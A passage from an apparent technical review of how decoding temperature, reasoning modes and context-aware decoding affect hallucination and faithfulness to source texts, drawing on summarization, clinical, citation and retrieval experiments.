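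BART's results on XSum are an exception to this pattern. Its error rate was about 76% at every value of p, even at p = 0.1, where sampling should almost match greedy decoding's 65.4%. On the same articles, PEGASUS followed the pattern, with an error rate of 68.3% both for greedy decoding and at p = 0.1, rising to 76.2% at p = 0.9. The BART runs on XSum probably did not apply the different values of p. The human ratings for sampling on XSum are of BART's summaries, so it is unclear how random the sampling was that produced the 32%.

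The high error rate on XSum under every method is clearly model error. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than 70% of the human-written reference summaries contain information not in the article. A model trained on such summaries learns to add unsupported details, and these can become its most probable output.

### Choosing summaries by checking the source

Wan and colleagues also tried two methods that compare possible summaries with the article.

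With reranking, beam search produces ten complete summaries, and a scoring program selects the one that best matches the article. The score combines four automatic measures, including DAE, with weights based on human judgments. Reranking helps only if one of the ten summaries is better than the most probable one, which beam search would otherwise return. The researchers found that larger beams often contained a better summary, but that the most probable summary improved only slightly.

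Lookahead checks the article while the model is still writing. At each step, the software takes the five most probable next tokens, completes the summary from each of them, and measures how closely the completed text matches the article. It then adds this measure, multiplied by a weight w, to the log probability of the text so far:

score = log(probability of the text so far) + w × (match between the completed summary and the article)

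In the researchers' illustration, the model gives "World" a higher probability than "British", but the summary that follows "World" contains unsupported content, so lookahead selects "British" instead.

| Method on XSum | No errors found by people | Major error found by people |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| Beam search with reranking | 49.5% | 36.5% |
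| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 31.5% |

The human ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores, because both methods select summaries using some of those same scores. On XSum, lookahead raised the share of error-free summaries by 11.5 percentage points over greedy decoding, nearly as much as switching from sampling to greedy decoding did. On CNN/DM, where beam search already reached 98%, both methods reached 98.5%.

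Part of the gain comes from staying closer to the article's wording, since a summary that copies the article's sentences is unlikely to misstate them. But the share of error-free summaries rose by 30% in relative terms compared with plain beam search, while a measure of how much the summaries rephrased the article fell by only 7%. The main drawback of lookahead was its speed, at 3 seconds per summary compared with 0.39 for greedy decoding.

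To avoid this delay, the researchers trained new copies of BART on summaries produced by the slower methods. A copy trained on lookahead summaries had a DAE error rate of 58.0% on XSum, compared with 65.4% for the original model. A separate series began with reranked summaries and used each new model to produce training data for the next. After five rounds, the rate fell to 45.9%. All these figures are for greedy decoding, so the improvement came from changing the logits, not from reducing randomness.

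BART and PEGASUS are far smaller than current models and had no training in following general instructions, so random sampling probably hurt their summaries more than it would hurt those of current models. The direction of the effect should carry over to current models better than its size.

### Clinical summaries

In *Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) had language models summarize medical texts such as radiology reports and conversations between doctors and patients. Before the main experiment, they tested GPT-3.5 at three temperatures. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure similarity to a reference summary.

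| Measure | What it compares | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short sequences of words | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 28.1 | 27.1 | 25.4 |
| BERTScore | Meaning | 89.6 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| MEDCON | Medical concepts | 28.2 | 27.5 | 25.3 |

The researchers chose a temperature of 0.1 for all their models. A temperature of 0.9 had the lowest score on every measure, but the scores at 0.1 and 0.5 differed by at most 1 point, and the researchers did not test temperature zero. The results therefore support avoiding high temperatures more than they support any particular low one. The instructions made a larger difference. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was a medical professional raised its MEDCON score from 30.7 to 35.5.

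None of these measures compares the summary with its source. If the reference summary leaves out a diagnosis that is in the doctor's notes, a model that includes it may lose points even though the notes support it. The references also contained errors, and one physician commented that the human writer of a summary was "hallucinating". Van Veen and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.2 between the four measures and physicians' judgments.

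In the main experiment, ten physicians compared summaries by GPT-4 with summaries by medical experts and found fewer errors in GPT-4's. All of GPT-4's summaries used T = 0.1, so this result shows that summaries generated at a low temperature can be accurate, but not that the low temperature made them accurate.

### Descriptions without a source text

*Can Hallucinations Help?* reports that hallucination scores rose with temperature when models described molecules, but this result is weaker evidence about summarization than it may seem. The models received a string encoding a molecule's structure, not a text to summarize. An automatic detector compared each description with one written by MolT5, a model that specialises in describing molecules.

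A correct statement that MolT5 had not made could therefore count as a hallucination, and a mistake that MolT5 had also made could count as correct. At T = 0.6, six of the seven models had consistency scores between 7% and 14%, and even a model trained on chemistry texts scored only 21%. The drop in consistency between T = 0.1 and T = 0.9 shows that random sampling moved the descriptions further from MolT5's, but not how often a model given an ordinary document would add something that isn't in it.

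## Experiments on cited claims, conversations and prompts with false details

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt contained a source that the researchers treated as correct. But models also cite works from memory, answer follow-up questions in long conversations, and receive documents that contain mistakes. Temperature made little difference in most tests of these situations, though some of the tests are weaker evidence about grounding than they appear to be.

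### Citing sources from memory

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested whether the works that a model cites support its claims. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The prompts include an instruction for the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims.

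For law, research and medicine, a program extracts claims with their citations, searches the web for each cited work and downloads its full text where possible. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, then checks whether the work exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. For programming, the judge marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

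Two people checked more than 120 claims by hand. The judge matched their joint verdict 97% of the time on whether the work existed as cited, and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed on the second question 92.5% of the time, so the judge was only a little less reliable than a person.

The researchers ran two models, GLM-4.7 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5, at more than one temperature. The table shows the share of claims that the judge marked as hallucinated, except for programming, where it shows the share of answers.

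| Subject | GLM, T = 0 | GLM, T = 0.6 | GLM, T = 1 | Claude, T = 0 | Claude, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 67.7% | 64.6% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| Research | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Medicine | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Programming | 59.2% | 60.3% | 57.5% | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| Average | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Neither average changed by more than 0.4 points, and Fan and colleagues call temperature's influence negligible. They could not have run the comparison on every model in the benchmark, because some providers fix the temperature.

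The averages stayed flat, but rates in individual subjects moved in opposite directions. Between T = 0 and T = 1, GLM's rate rose by 1.7 points in law and fell by 1.7 points in programming. Claude's rose by 1.3 points in law and fell by 0.5 to 1.8 points in the other three subjects. The largest gap between temperatures was in GLM's rate for law, which was 64.6% at T = 0.6 and 69.4% at T = 1.

Most of these changes are small enough to be chance. Each figure for law, research and medicine rests on at most 1,500 claims from 100 conversations. If the claims were independent, two runs with the same true rate of about 67% would differ by more than 3.4 points only one time in 20. Claims from one conversation often share an error, so the real margin is wider. A gap of 4.8 points is also less surprising when it is the largest of 16 possible comparisons. Both models did slightly worse in law at T =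 1 than at T = 0, so a small effect there is possible, but two models are too few to establish it.

An average can also hide changes within a subject. If a higher temperature led a model to invent fewer works but misreport more real ones, the total might stay the same. Because the rate is a share of claims, with at most five sampled from each answer, it would not rise if a model began to write longer answers with more unsupported claims.

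The models had no web search in these runs, although the judge did, so both the source and its contents had to come from their training. This differs from answering a question about a lease in the prompt. Suppose a model can name a real court case but can't reliably give the page of the relevant passage. It gives one wrong page a probability of 10% and the right page 2%, and spreads the rest over other pages. Greedy decoding is wrong every time, and sampling at T = 1 is wrong 98% of the time. No temperature helps much when the model lacks the information, so we would expect temperature to make little difference in these runs even if it mattered a great deal when the source is in the prompt.

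Web search had a far larger effect than temperature. It cut Claude's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, although the rate in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. The table shows the two kinds of failure on research questions.

| Model | Work not as cited, no search | Work not as cited, with search | Claim unsupported, no search | Claim unsupported, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
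| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

Search nearly eliminated wrong references, but GPT-5.2 still misreported the contents of its sources about half the time. Fan and colleagues say this was partly because the models could not open PDF files directly from the links they found. The published temperature comparison covers only the runs without search. A comparison with search turned on would come much closer to testing grounding.

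Fan and colleagues chose not to supply documents. They argue that tests that supply documents partly measure whether a model obeys an instruction to use only the document, and so may not isolate its tendency to hallucinate. But someone building a tool that answers questions about leases needs the model to obey that instruction.

### Errors that carry over in a conversation

In this benchmark, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there were narrower. Models sometimes repeated their own false citations. On research questions, 34 of the 166 incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first answers reappeared in later answers, as did 10 of the 256 in Claude Opus 4.5's. A false citation becomes part of the input for every later answer, and lowering the temperature does not remove it.

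In an older experiment, reported in *HalluDial*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) used 4,094 conversations in which each of the 18,357 turns comes with a short passage of background knowledge. They told models to reply in at most 80 words and to make only claims that the passage and the conversation could support. For example, if the passage says that the Chicago area has more than four million employees, a reply that says one million is a hallucination.

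As the temperature rose, the hallucination rate stayed low and fairly stable at first, then increased steeply. The theory predicts this shape, and Windisch and colleagues saw the same pattern when GPT-4o extracted numbers from abstracts.

Luo and colleagues also compared models at T = 1. GPT-4o hallucinated in 2.8% of its replies and Llama-2-7B in 10.9%. Conversations averaged about 4.5 turns, so if errors were independent, GPT-4o's rate would lead to at least one hallucination in about 12% of conversations. The measured figure was 11.7%. A setting that lowered the rate per reply by one percentage point would therefore prevent hallucinations in roughly four conversations in 100.

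The experiment's weak point is its judge, HalluJudge, a small model that Luo and colleagues trained largely on GPT-4's verdicts. HalluJudge was right on 79.4% of ordinary replies, but GPT-4 had found hallucinations in only 23.6% of such replies, so a judge that never reported a hallucination would have scored about 76%. HalluJudge's published scores imply that it caught fewer than one in five of the hallucinations that GPT-4 had marked. Its hallucination rates were also lower, averaging 6.0% for the same five models at T = 1 that produced GPT-4's 23.6%.

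Such a judge could easily miss a gradual change. If it catches 18% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 2% of sound replies, a real increase in the hallucination rate from 20% to 25% would appear as less than one point. The stable stretch at low temperatures is therefore weak evidence that temperature has no effect there. The steep rise is more trustworthy, because the judge was 98% accurate at telling sound replies from ones that GPT-4 had deliberately falsified, which suggests that it can detect blatant errors.

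Unlike in the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, a model's own earlier replies did little harm here. Most models hallucinated slightly less when the conversation contained their own replies than when it contained correct reference replies. For one version of GPT-4, the rate was 6.7% with its own replies and 8.9% with the reference replies. The two benchmarks probably differ because this one gives the model a new passage at every turn, so the model depends less on what it wrote before.

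### When the source itself is false

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to a source that contains a false detail. They wrote 300 short descriptions of invented patients, each with one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease that does not exist. Physicians checked the descriptions. The researchers gave them to six models under three conditions: with standard settings, with a warning in the prompt, and at temperature zero. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the made-up detail.

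With standard settings, the models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of cases on average. The warning cut this average to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly improve the results. *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, describes the warning as a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate.

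The experiment produced 5,400 responses, 1,800 per condition, which was enough to detect a substantial benefit from temperature zero. If the responses were independent, a true reduction of 5 points would have had almost a 90% chance of reaching statistical significance. A reduction of 1 or 2 points could easily have gone undetected, but the warning's effect was more than ten times that size.

The result is weak evidence on whether temperature zero keeps a model closer to its source, because staying close to the source can be the error when a prompt contains false details. Suppose a lease charges the tenant a "Corvane levy" of €40, and no such tax exists. If a user asks which charges the lease lists, the grounded answer includes the levy. A model that omits it or replaces it with a real tax has extracted the data incorrectly. If the user asks what the levy pays for and the model describes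 a local road fund, the answer is neither grounded nor factual, since the lease mentions no road fund and the levy doesn't exist.

Omar and colleagues measured something closer to the second case, in which a model builds on a false premise instead of questioning it. As with the pet deposit questions, greedy decoding would make this error more frequent where the model is more likely to accept the premise and less frequent where it is more likely to question it. The two effects can cancel out across 300 cases.

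The warning works by making the model rely less on its input, which is a drawback when the task is to copy names and amounts exactly. Zhou and colleagues saw this effect when they told models that their own knowledge could override the documents. Adding a warning like Omar's to an extraction tool might therefore lead to fewer false facts about the world but more departures from the document. For extraction, it may be safer to have the model copy the text as written and flag suspicious details separately.

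Newer models also accept false premises at temperature zero. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), researchers inserted a false statement into conversations, using greedy decoding in the main runs. GPT-5.4 Mini refused to present a wrong chemical formula for water as fact, but Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite accepted a false account of how the First World War began and invented a detailed mechanism involving a "royal tripwire". The paper's separate test of temperature had only six runs for each combination of settings, which is too few to measure a modest effect. If a model adopted the premise half the time, more than two-thirds of such tests would show a rate of at most 33% or at least 67%.

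### Images as sources

When the source is an image, the effect of temperature ranges from large to barely noticeable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, had early models describe photographs and measured how often the descriptions included something that was not there. The rate rose from 24.7% at T = 0.2 to 26.6% at 0.4, 31.1% at 0.6, 33.0% at 0.8 and 35.9% at T = 1. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, also gave 24.7%, so going below 0.2 gained nothing. Their automatic judge agreed with human labels only 61% of the time, which makes the levels uncertain, but a steady rise over 5,000 test images is unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues also report that greedy decoding beat top-p sampling for all four models on a test that asks whether an object is in a picture. By contrast, Gu, Chen and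 colleagues (2025), in *MedVH*, found minimal variation across temperatures when GPT-4V answered multiple-choice medical questions, mostly about chest X-rays. GPT-4V got only 38% of these questions right in the main test, so a lack of medical knowledge probably caused most of its errors. Even with greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a sentence-level hallucination rate of 47.9% in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), on a measure that counts mentioned objects that are not in the image.

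### Tests without a source

Much of the general advice about temperature rests on tests that give the model no source text. In the best known of these, Renze and Guven found no significant change in accuracy between T = 0 and T = 1. They gave GPT-3.5 an exam of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of ten sets, in subjects such as science, law, medicine and maths, and had it answer each question ten times at each temperature. If temperature had no effect, differences at least as large as those they observed would occur about 40% of the time. They also tested eight other models on a 100-question version and again found no significant changes. When they raised GPT-3.5's temperature above 1, accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at about T = 1.6, where the text was incoherent.

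Two of the ten sets, one on analytical reasoning and one on maths, did show statistically significant differences. Renze and Guven attributed these to how errors are distributed under greedy decoding. At temperature zero, GPT-3.5 tended to answer a question correctly in all ten attempts or in none, while at higher temperatures its results on the same question were mixed. The average over all questions stayed similar, as in the evenly split case of the pet deposit example.

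Other tests without a source text found larger or smaller effects. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), a Llama 3 base model answered 59.2% of trivia questions correctly at T = 0.1 and 33.6% at T = 2. The decline fits the earlier finding that base models are especially sensitive to temperature, but T = 2 is well above the settings people normally use. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) gave models creative tasks. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced GPT-4o mini's rate of defective hallucinations from 5.0% to 4.5%, the largest change among the models.

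These experiments cannot settle whether temperature zero improves grounding, because a source changes the probabilities that temperature acts on. Suppose a model answering from memory gives the right date a probability of 60% and one wrong date 40%. Greedy decoding is then 40 percentage points more accurate than sampling at T = 1. If the model is given a lease that states the date, the probability of the right date may rise to 99%, which would shrink the advantage to one point. In this case, a test without the lease would greatly overstate the benefit of temperature zero for a model that has it.

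It could also understate the benefit. If a model never learned the answer to a question, it will be wrong at any temperature, whereas a long summary of a document the model handles well may contain dozens of points where sampling can introduce an error. Trivia questions also can't test grounding failures that require a source, such as those that occur when a passage conflicts with what the model learned in training or when a document omits the answer.

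Two parts of Renze and Guven's exam, law school reading comprehension and SAT English, come closer to testing grounding because they ask about passages. GPT-3.5's accuracy on both hardly varied with temperature (p = 0.946 and p = 0.950). But the score depends only on the option the model picks, so GPT-3.5 could have misquoted the passage in its step-by-step reasoning and still received full marks.

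## Temperature zero in deployed systems

Developers often first read advice about temperature in a model provider's documentation. According to *Temperature*, Cohere's guide for users of its models, "High temperature means more randomness and less grounding." Cohere recommends values below 1 for tasks with a correct answer, such as question answering or summarization, and warns that a model may not use retrieved documents correctly at high temperatures. It treats repetitive output as a sign that the temperature is too low.

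Cohere gives no evidence for this advice. The experiments on extraction and summarization support its warning about high temperatures, and Roig's counts of generation loops support its warning about repetition. Cohere also says users can raise the temperature "much higher" with long prompts, because models grow more confident as a sequence gets longer. That claim is less certain. Yang and colleagues did find that Llama models usually had fewer plausible next tokens as they wrote more, but a model can be confident about most of an answer and uncertain about the one token that matters. After reading a 50-page lease with no pet clause, it may still give an invented pet deposit almost the same probability as abstaining.

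### Low temperature as one safeguard among several

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes MedROAD V3, a system that estimates every five minutes how likely a patient in cardiac intensive care is to deteriorate. When the risk passes a threshold, Anthropic's model Claude, running at a temperature of 0.2, writes an explanation of the alert for the patient's chart.

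The system has other precautions besides the low temperature. Claude's task is to summarize the risk score and the measurements that contributed to it, not to diagnose the patient. The system then checks whether the data support the text and whether it has the required form. If the text fails a check, the system replaces it with a fixed template.

Unlike a lower temperature, these checks can catch model errors. If Claude writes that a patient's heart rate is 118 when the record has 108, a filter can reject the text even if 118 was the most probable token. Boulanger tested the risk scores on past patient records but has not validated the explanations clinically, so it is unclear how much the temperature of 0.2 contributes.

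### Providers are withdrawing the setting

In its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Google contradicts the common recommendation and strongly advises leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex maths and reasoning tasks, though it acknowledges that adjusting the temperature often helped earlier models.

The warning includes no figures, and some users dispute it. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user complains that Gemini 3.1 Pro at temperature 1.0 makes many unrequested changes to code, such as deleting the lines that record what a program does. These changes depart from the source, but a single complaint can't show that a lower temperature would prevent them.

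In their tests of cited claims, Fan and colleagues followed Google's advice and ran Gemini at 1.0. They ran most other models at zero, but left OpenAI's GPT-5 models at the default because they found that the temperature was "not configurable". However, according to a table that a user posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off, which is one of the modes Fan and colleagues tested. Their ranking therefore compares models at different temperatures, but this probably matters little because temperature had only a small effect in the two models they tested at several settings.

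By late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all restricted the setting on newer models.

| Model | What happens if a developer sets the temperature to zero |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | These models do not support the setting |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | The setting works only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | The service ignores the setting |
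| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Fable 5.1 | The request fails with an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5, through OpenRouter | The service ignores the setting |

The rules for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. The company also tells developers to remove the option that returns the probabilities of alternative tokens whenever reasoning is on, so developers cannot compare the probabilities of the first and second choices.

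Google deprecated the temperature setting on 21 July 2026, according to TechDevNotes (2026), which tracks changes to developer documentation. The change applies to Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all later models, and Google says that future generations will reject requests that include the setting. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* confirms that Gemini 3.7 Flash ignores temperature, and *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, also from Google, tells developers to delete it.

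*Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a blog post for developers, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 rejects any temperature other than the default. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many providers' models, documents the same behaviour for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 has the same programming interface as Fable 5.1, so it presumably rejects non-default temperatures too.

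OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, drops the temperature from requests to Sonnet 5 without returning an error or a warning. A developer could believe for months that a product runs at temperature zero when it doesn't. An experiment that varied the temperature through such a service would also find no effect, because every run would use the same setting. A developer can check by requesting the opening of a story several times at temperature zero. If the first few words differ widely, the model is probably not using greedy decoding.

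Where OpenAI still allows temperature zero, developers must turn off reasoning to use it, which can do more harm than good. On Roig's benchmark, reasoning reduced fabrication in GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, far more than changing the temperature did for most models. But reasoning increased fabrication in Qwen3.6-27B, so developers need to test its effect on their own documents.

People who run open-weight models on their own computers can still choose any temperature, so they have to decide whether a low one suits a reasoning model.

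### Why reasoning models use sampling

Reasoning models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, which depends on varied attempts. The model attempts the same problem several times with random sampling, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 20% to the right approach to a problem and 80% to a wrong one. In eight sampled attempts, the chance that at least one takes the right approach is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and training can then reinforce that approach. With greedy decoding, all eight attempts would take the wrong approach, and training would have no successful attempt to reinforce.

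This process adapts the model's probabilities to text that it sampled, often at a temperature near 1. Training may leave several approaches to a difficult step with substantial probabilities, so a model that fails with one can later try another. Greedy decoding removes that variety, which can lead to the kind of loop that Pipis and colleagues studied.

Sampling errors may also do less harm in a model's reasoning than in its final answer. If a model samples the wrong year while reasoning about a lease, it can go back to the text and correct itself before it replies. A model that answers directly doesn't have that chance.

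Google says that Gemini 3's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting" but doesn't explain how, so this account of its advice is partly a guess. Other evidence suggests that temperature zero often does little harm. The reasoning model GLM-4.7 did about equally well at all three temperatures that Fan and colleagues tested, and Chen and colleagues found that a small reasoning model did slightly better with greedy decoding on two of three benchmarks. The clearest danger is looping, which Roig observed in GLM-4.7 with very long documents.

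The standard advice therefore fits best where a model gives a short answer without reasoning first. For reasoning models, a compromise is to sample the reasoning and decode only the final answer greedily, as Chen and colleagues did with some success. But developers can't do this on a service that applies one temperature to the whole output or doesn't let them set the temperature.

### What Google suggests instead

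Google recommends that developers who want more consistent output put explicit rules for the task in a system instruction, the standing text that precedes the user's request. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google also suggests adjusting how much the model reasons and using a response schema, which specifies the fields an answer must contain and the type of value in each.

A schema controls the form of the answer more than its content. It can ensure that the output for every lease has a number in the "pet deposit" field, but the number may be €200 in one run and €300 in the next. If the lease doesn't mention pets, a schema that requires a number prevents the model from abstaining. The developer can avoid this by allowing the field to be empty.

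Instructions can strongly affect content. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) told Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from three retrieved passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". When the passages were unrelated to the question, the model abstained in all 147 runs. When given no passages and told to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, so it had often abstained on questions it could have answered from memory.

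The temperature was 0.1 in both conditions. Changing the instruction and passages was enough to make the model go from answering most questions to answering none. These passages were obviously irrelevant, however, and a lease that discusses deposits but not pets would be a harder test.

### Why the same request can give different answers

Cohere tells developers that a temperature of zero "will always yield the same output". According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide*, Anthropic says it never guaranteed identical outputs. Anthropic's position is the accurate one for most hosted models, because rounding and changing batch sizes can shift the logits slightly between runs.

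A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions for each token.

Batch size affects the order of additions because of how a graphics chip divides the work among many small processors, called cores. When a batch contains many requests, each core can do all the additions for one request. When there are only a few requests, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split one request's additions among several cores and combine the subtotals, which means the same numbers are added in a different order.

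Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that a language model's output varies because the chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order. When he repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last digit. A server that received the same batch again would also return the same answers. But users can't control who else is sending requests, so to them the output varies at random. The same problem affects models that run on other kinds of chips.

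The change in the logits is usually too small to matter unless two tokens are almost tied. Suppose that 2019 has a logit of 2.00 and 2018 has 1.99, and that a different batch size raises the logit of 2018 to 2.01. Greedy decoding switches from 2019 to 2018. With sampling at T = 1, the probability of 2019 would fall only from 50.25% to 49.75%. So at temperature zero, the year a tenant receives could depend on how busy the server is.

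Once one token differs, the rest of the text diverges further. In He's experiment with questions about Richard Feynman, 1,000 runs produced 80 versions of a 1,000-token answer. The most common version appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random had at most an 8% chance of matching in full. But the first 102 tokens were identical in every run, so a request for a short answer might have produced the same text every time. Consistency at temperature zero depends heavily on the answer's length, and also on how many near-ties it contains.

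### How to make output repeatable

The replacement routines by He always add numbers in the same order. The hardest part to change was attention, which draws on earlier tokens. Normally the software divides the earlier text into as many pieces as it needs to keep the chip busy. He fixed the size of the pieces instead, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232.

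Making answers repeatable slows generation. With a small Qwen model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, report that they built in the method and reduced the average slowdown from He's 61.5% to 34.35%. Their version also accepts a seed for each request, so users can repeat an answer exactly at temperatures above zero.

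These remedies require control over the server. For most products, the blogger zansara recommends the simpler remedy of saving the first answer and returning it whenever the same request arrives again. This works even if the provider ignores the temperature setting. It fails if the request contains something that changes, such as the current time or newly retrieved documents. It also preserves mistakes. If the first answer about a lease gives the wrong year, everyone who sends the same request will get that year until someone deletes the saved copy.

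### Repeatability and correctness

Fasolino measured how much a model's answers still vary at a low temperature when it works from retrieved passages. He mainly studied what happens when someone tampers with the passages, but he included 147 control pairs in which the model received the same prompt twice at T = 0.1.

The two answers matched word for word in 130 of the 147 pairs (88.4%). Differences in wording almost never affected whether the answer was right. One set of runs produced 115 correct answers and the other 114, and only one pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. Some of the differences in wording may come from the little randomness that remains at T = 0.1, so the experiment does not measure rounding alone. It also used only 37 distinct questions and one small model.

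Knowing how much a system varies by chance makes it easier to test. In an earlier version of the study, Fasolino compared ordinary answers with answers from a condition that was supposed to contain no tampering. The ordinary answers were correct 115 times, and the others were correct 102 times. Fasolino attributed part of this gap to random variation, but a reviewer doubted it because 14 answers had changed from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right. If both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about one time in 1,000. A programming error had caused the gap by requesting one tampered passage even in the condition that was supposed to have none.

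If the output had been fully repeatable, Fasolino could have ruled out random variation from the start, because any difference between the two conditions would have come from a difference in the prompts. Repeatability also helps with audits. If a tenant disputes an answer, the company can rerun the request and examine how the system produced the answer, provided it has kept the same model, software and documents.

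Repeated answers can still be wrong. In 32 of Fasolino's 147 control pairs, neither answer was correct. Many of these were probably abstentions, which can be the right response when retrieval misses the relevant passage. The rest were wrong answers that the model gave twice, so a developer who checked only whether the two runs agreed on the facts could have missed them.

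## Decoding methods that use the source, and checks that need random samples

Temperature cannot correct an answer when the wrong token has the highest logit. Some other decoding methods can, because they choose tokens based partly on how much the source changes each logit.

### Comparing predictions with and without the source

The best known of these methods is context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023). At each step the model computes its logits twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without it, and the software combines them:

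score = (1 + a) × (logit with source) − a × (logit without source)

This equals the logit with the source plus a times the change the source makes to it, so a token's score rises if the source makes the token more likely. Setting a to 0 gives ordinary decoding. The software uses the scores as new logits and picks a token greedily or at random.

In the earlier example, a press release names a company's new chief executive, but the model remembers her predecessor from training.

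| Name | Logit with the press release | Logit without it | Score at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chief executive | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Predecessor | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |

Ordinary greedy decoding outputs the predecessor's name, while greedy decoding on the scores outputs the new chief executive's. Changing the temperature cannot switch the output from one name to the other, but in this example any value of a above 0.2 does. With sampling at T = 1, using the scores raises the probability of the right name from 38% to 68%.

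Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on questions whose passages had the original answer replaced with a different name. With ordinary greedy decoding, a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time, and context-aware decoding raised this to 37.7%. Both runs picked the top-scoring token, so less randomness cannot explain the gain. FLAN-T5 11B, a model trained to follow instructions, improved less, from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the original passages, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which the researchers attribute to the model's earlier training on those questions.

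Their results on news summaries are harder to interpret. On XSum, LLaMA's score on an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 47.7 to 66.4, but the baseline was random sampling with a top-p of 0.9, and context-aware decoding can itself reduce randomness. If two tokens have equal logits without the source, a = 0.5 multiplies the gap between their logits with the source by 1.5, as a temperature of 0.67 would. Greedy decoding may therefore give some of the same gain, since Wan and colleagues found it much more faithful than top-p sampling on similar articles. Xu (2023) repeated the news experiments and extended them to summaries that answer a user's query, where the method also reduced hallucination.

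### When the contrast does harm

Context-aware decoding favours whatever the source makes more likely, which is not always the right answer. Suppose a press release quotes a chief executive the model already knows and a finance director it doesn't. When asked to name the chief executive, the model gives the right name a logit of 5.0 with the source and 4.0 without it, and gives the finance director's name 4.5 with the source and 1.0 without it. At a = 0.5 the scores become 5.5 and 6.25, so the method picks the finance director, even though the right name had the higher logit with the source.

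*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) measured this trade-off in six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered from ordinary passages and from passages that contradicted what the models had learned. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how well the answers match the passage.

| Method | Contradicting passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
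| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |

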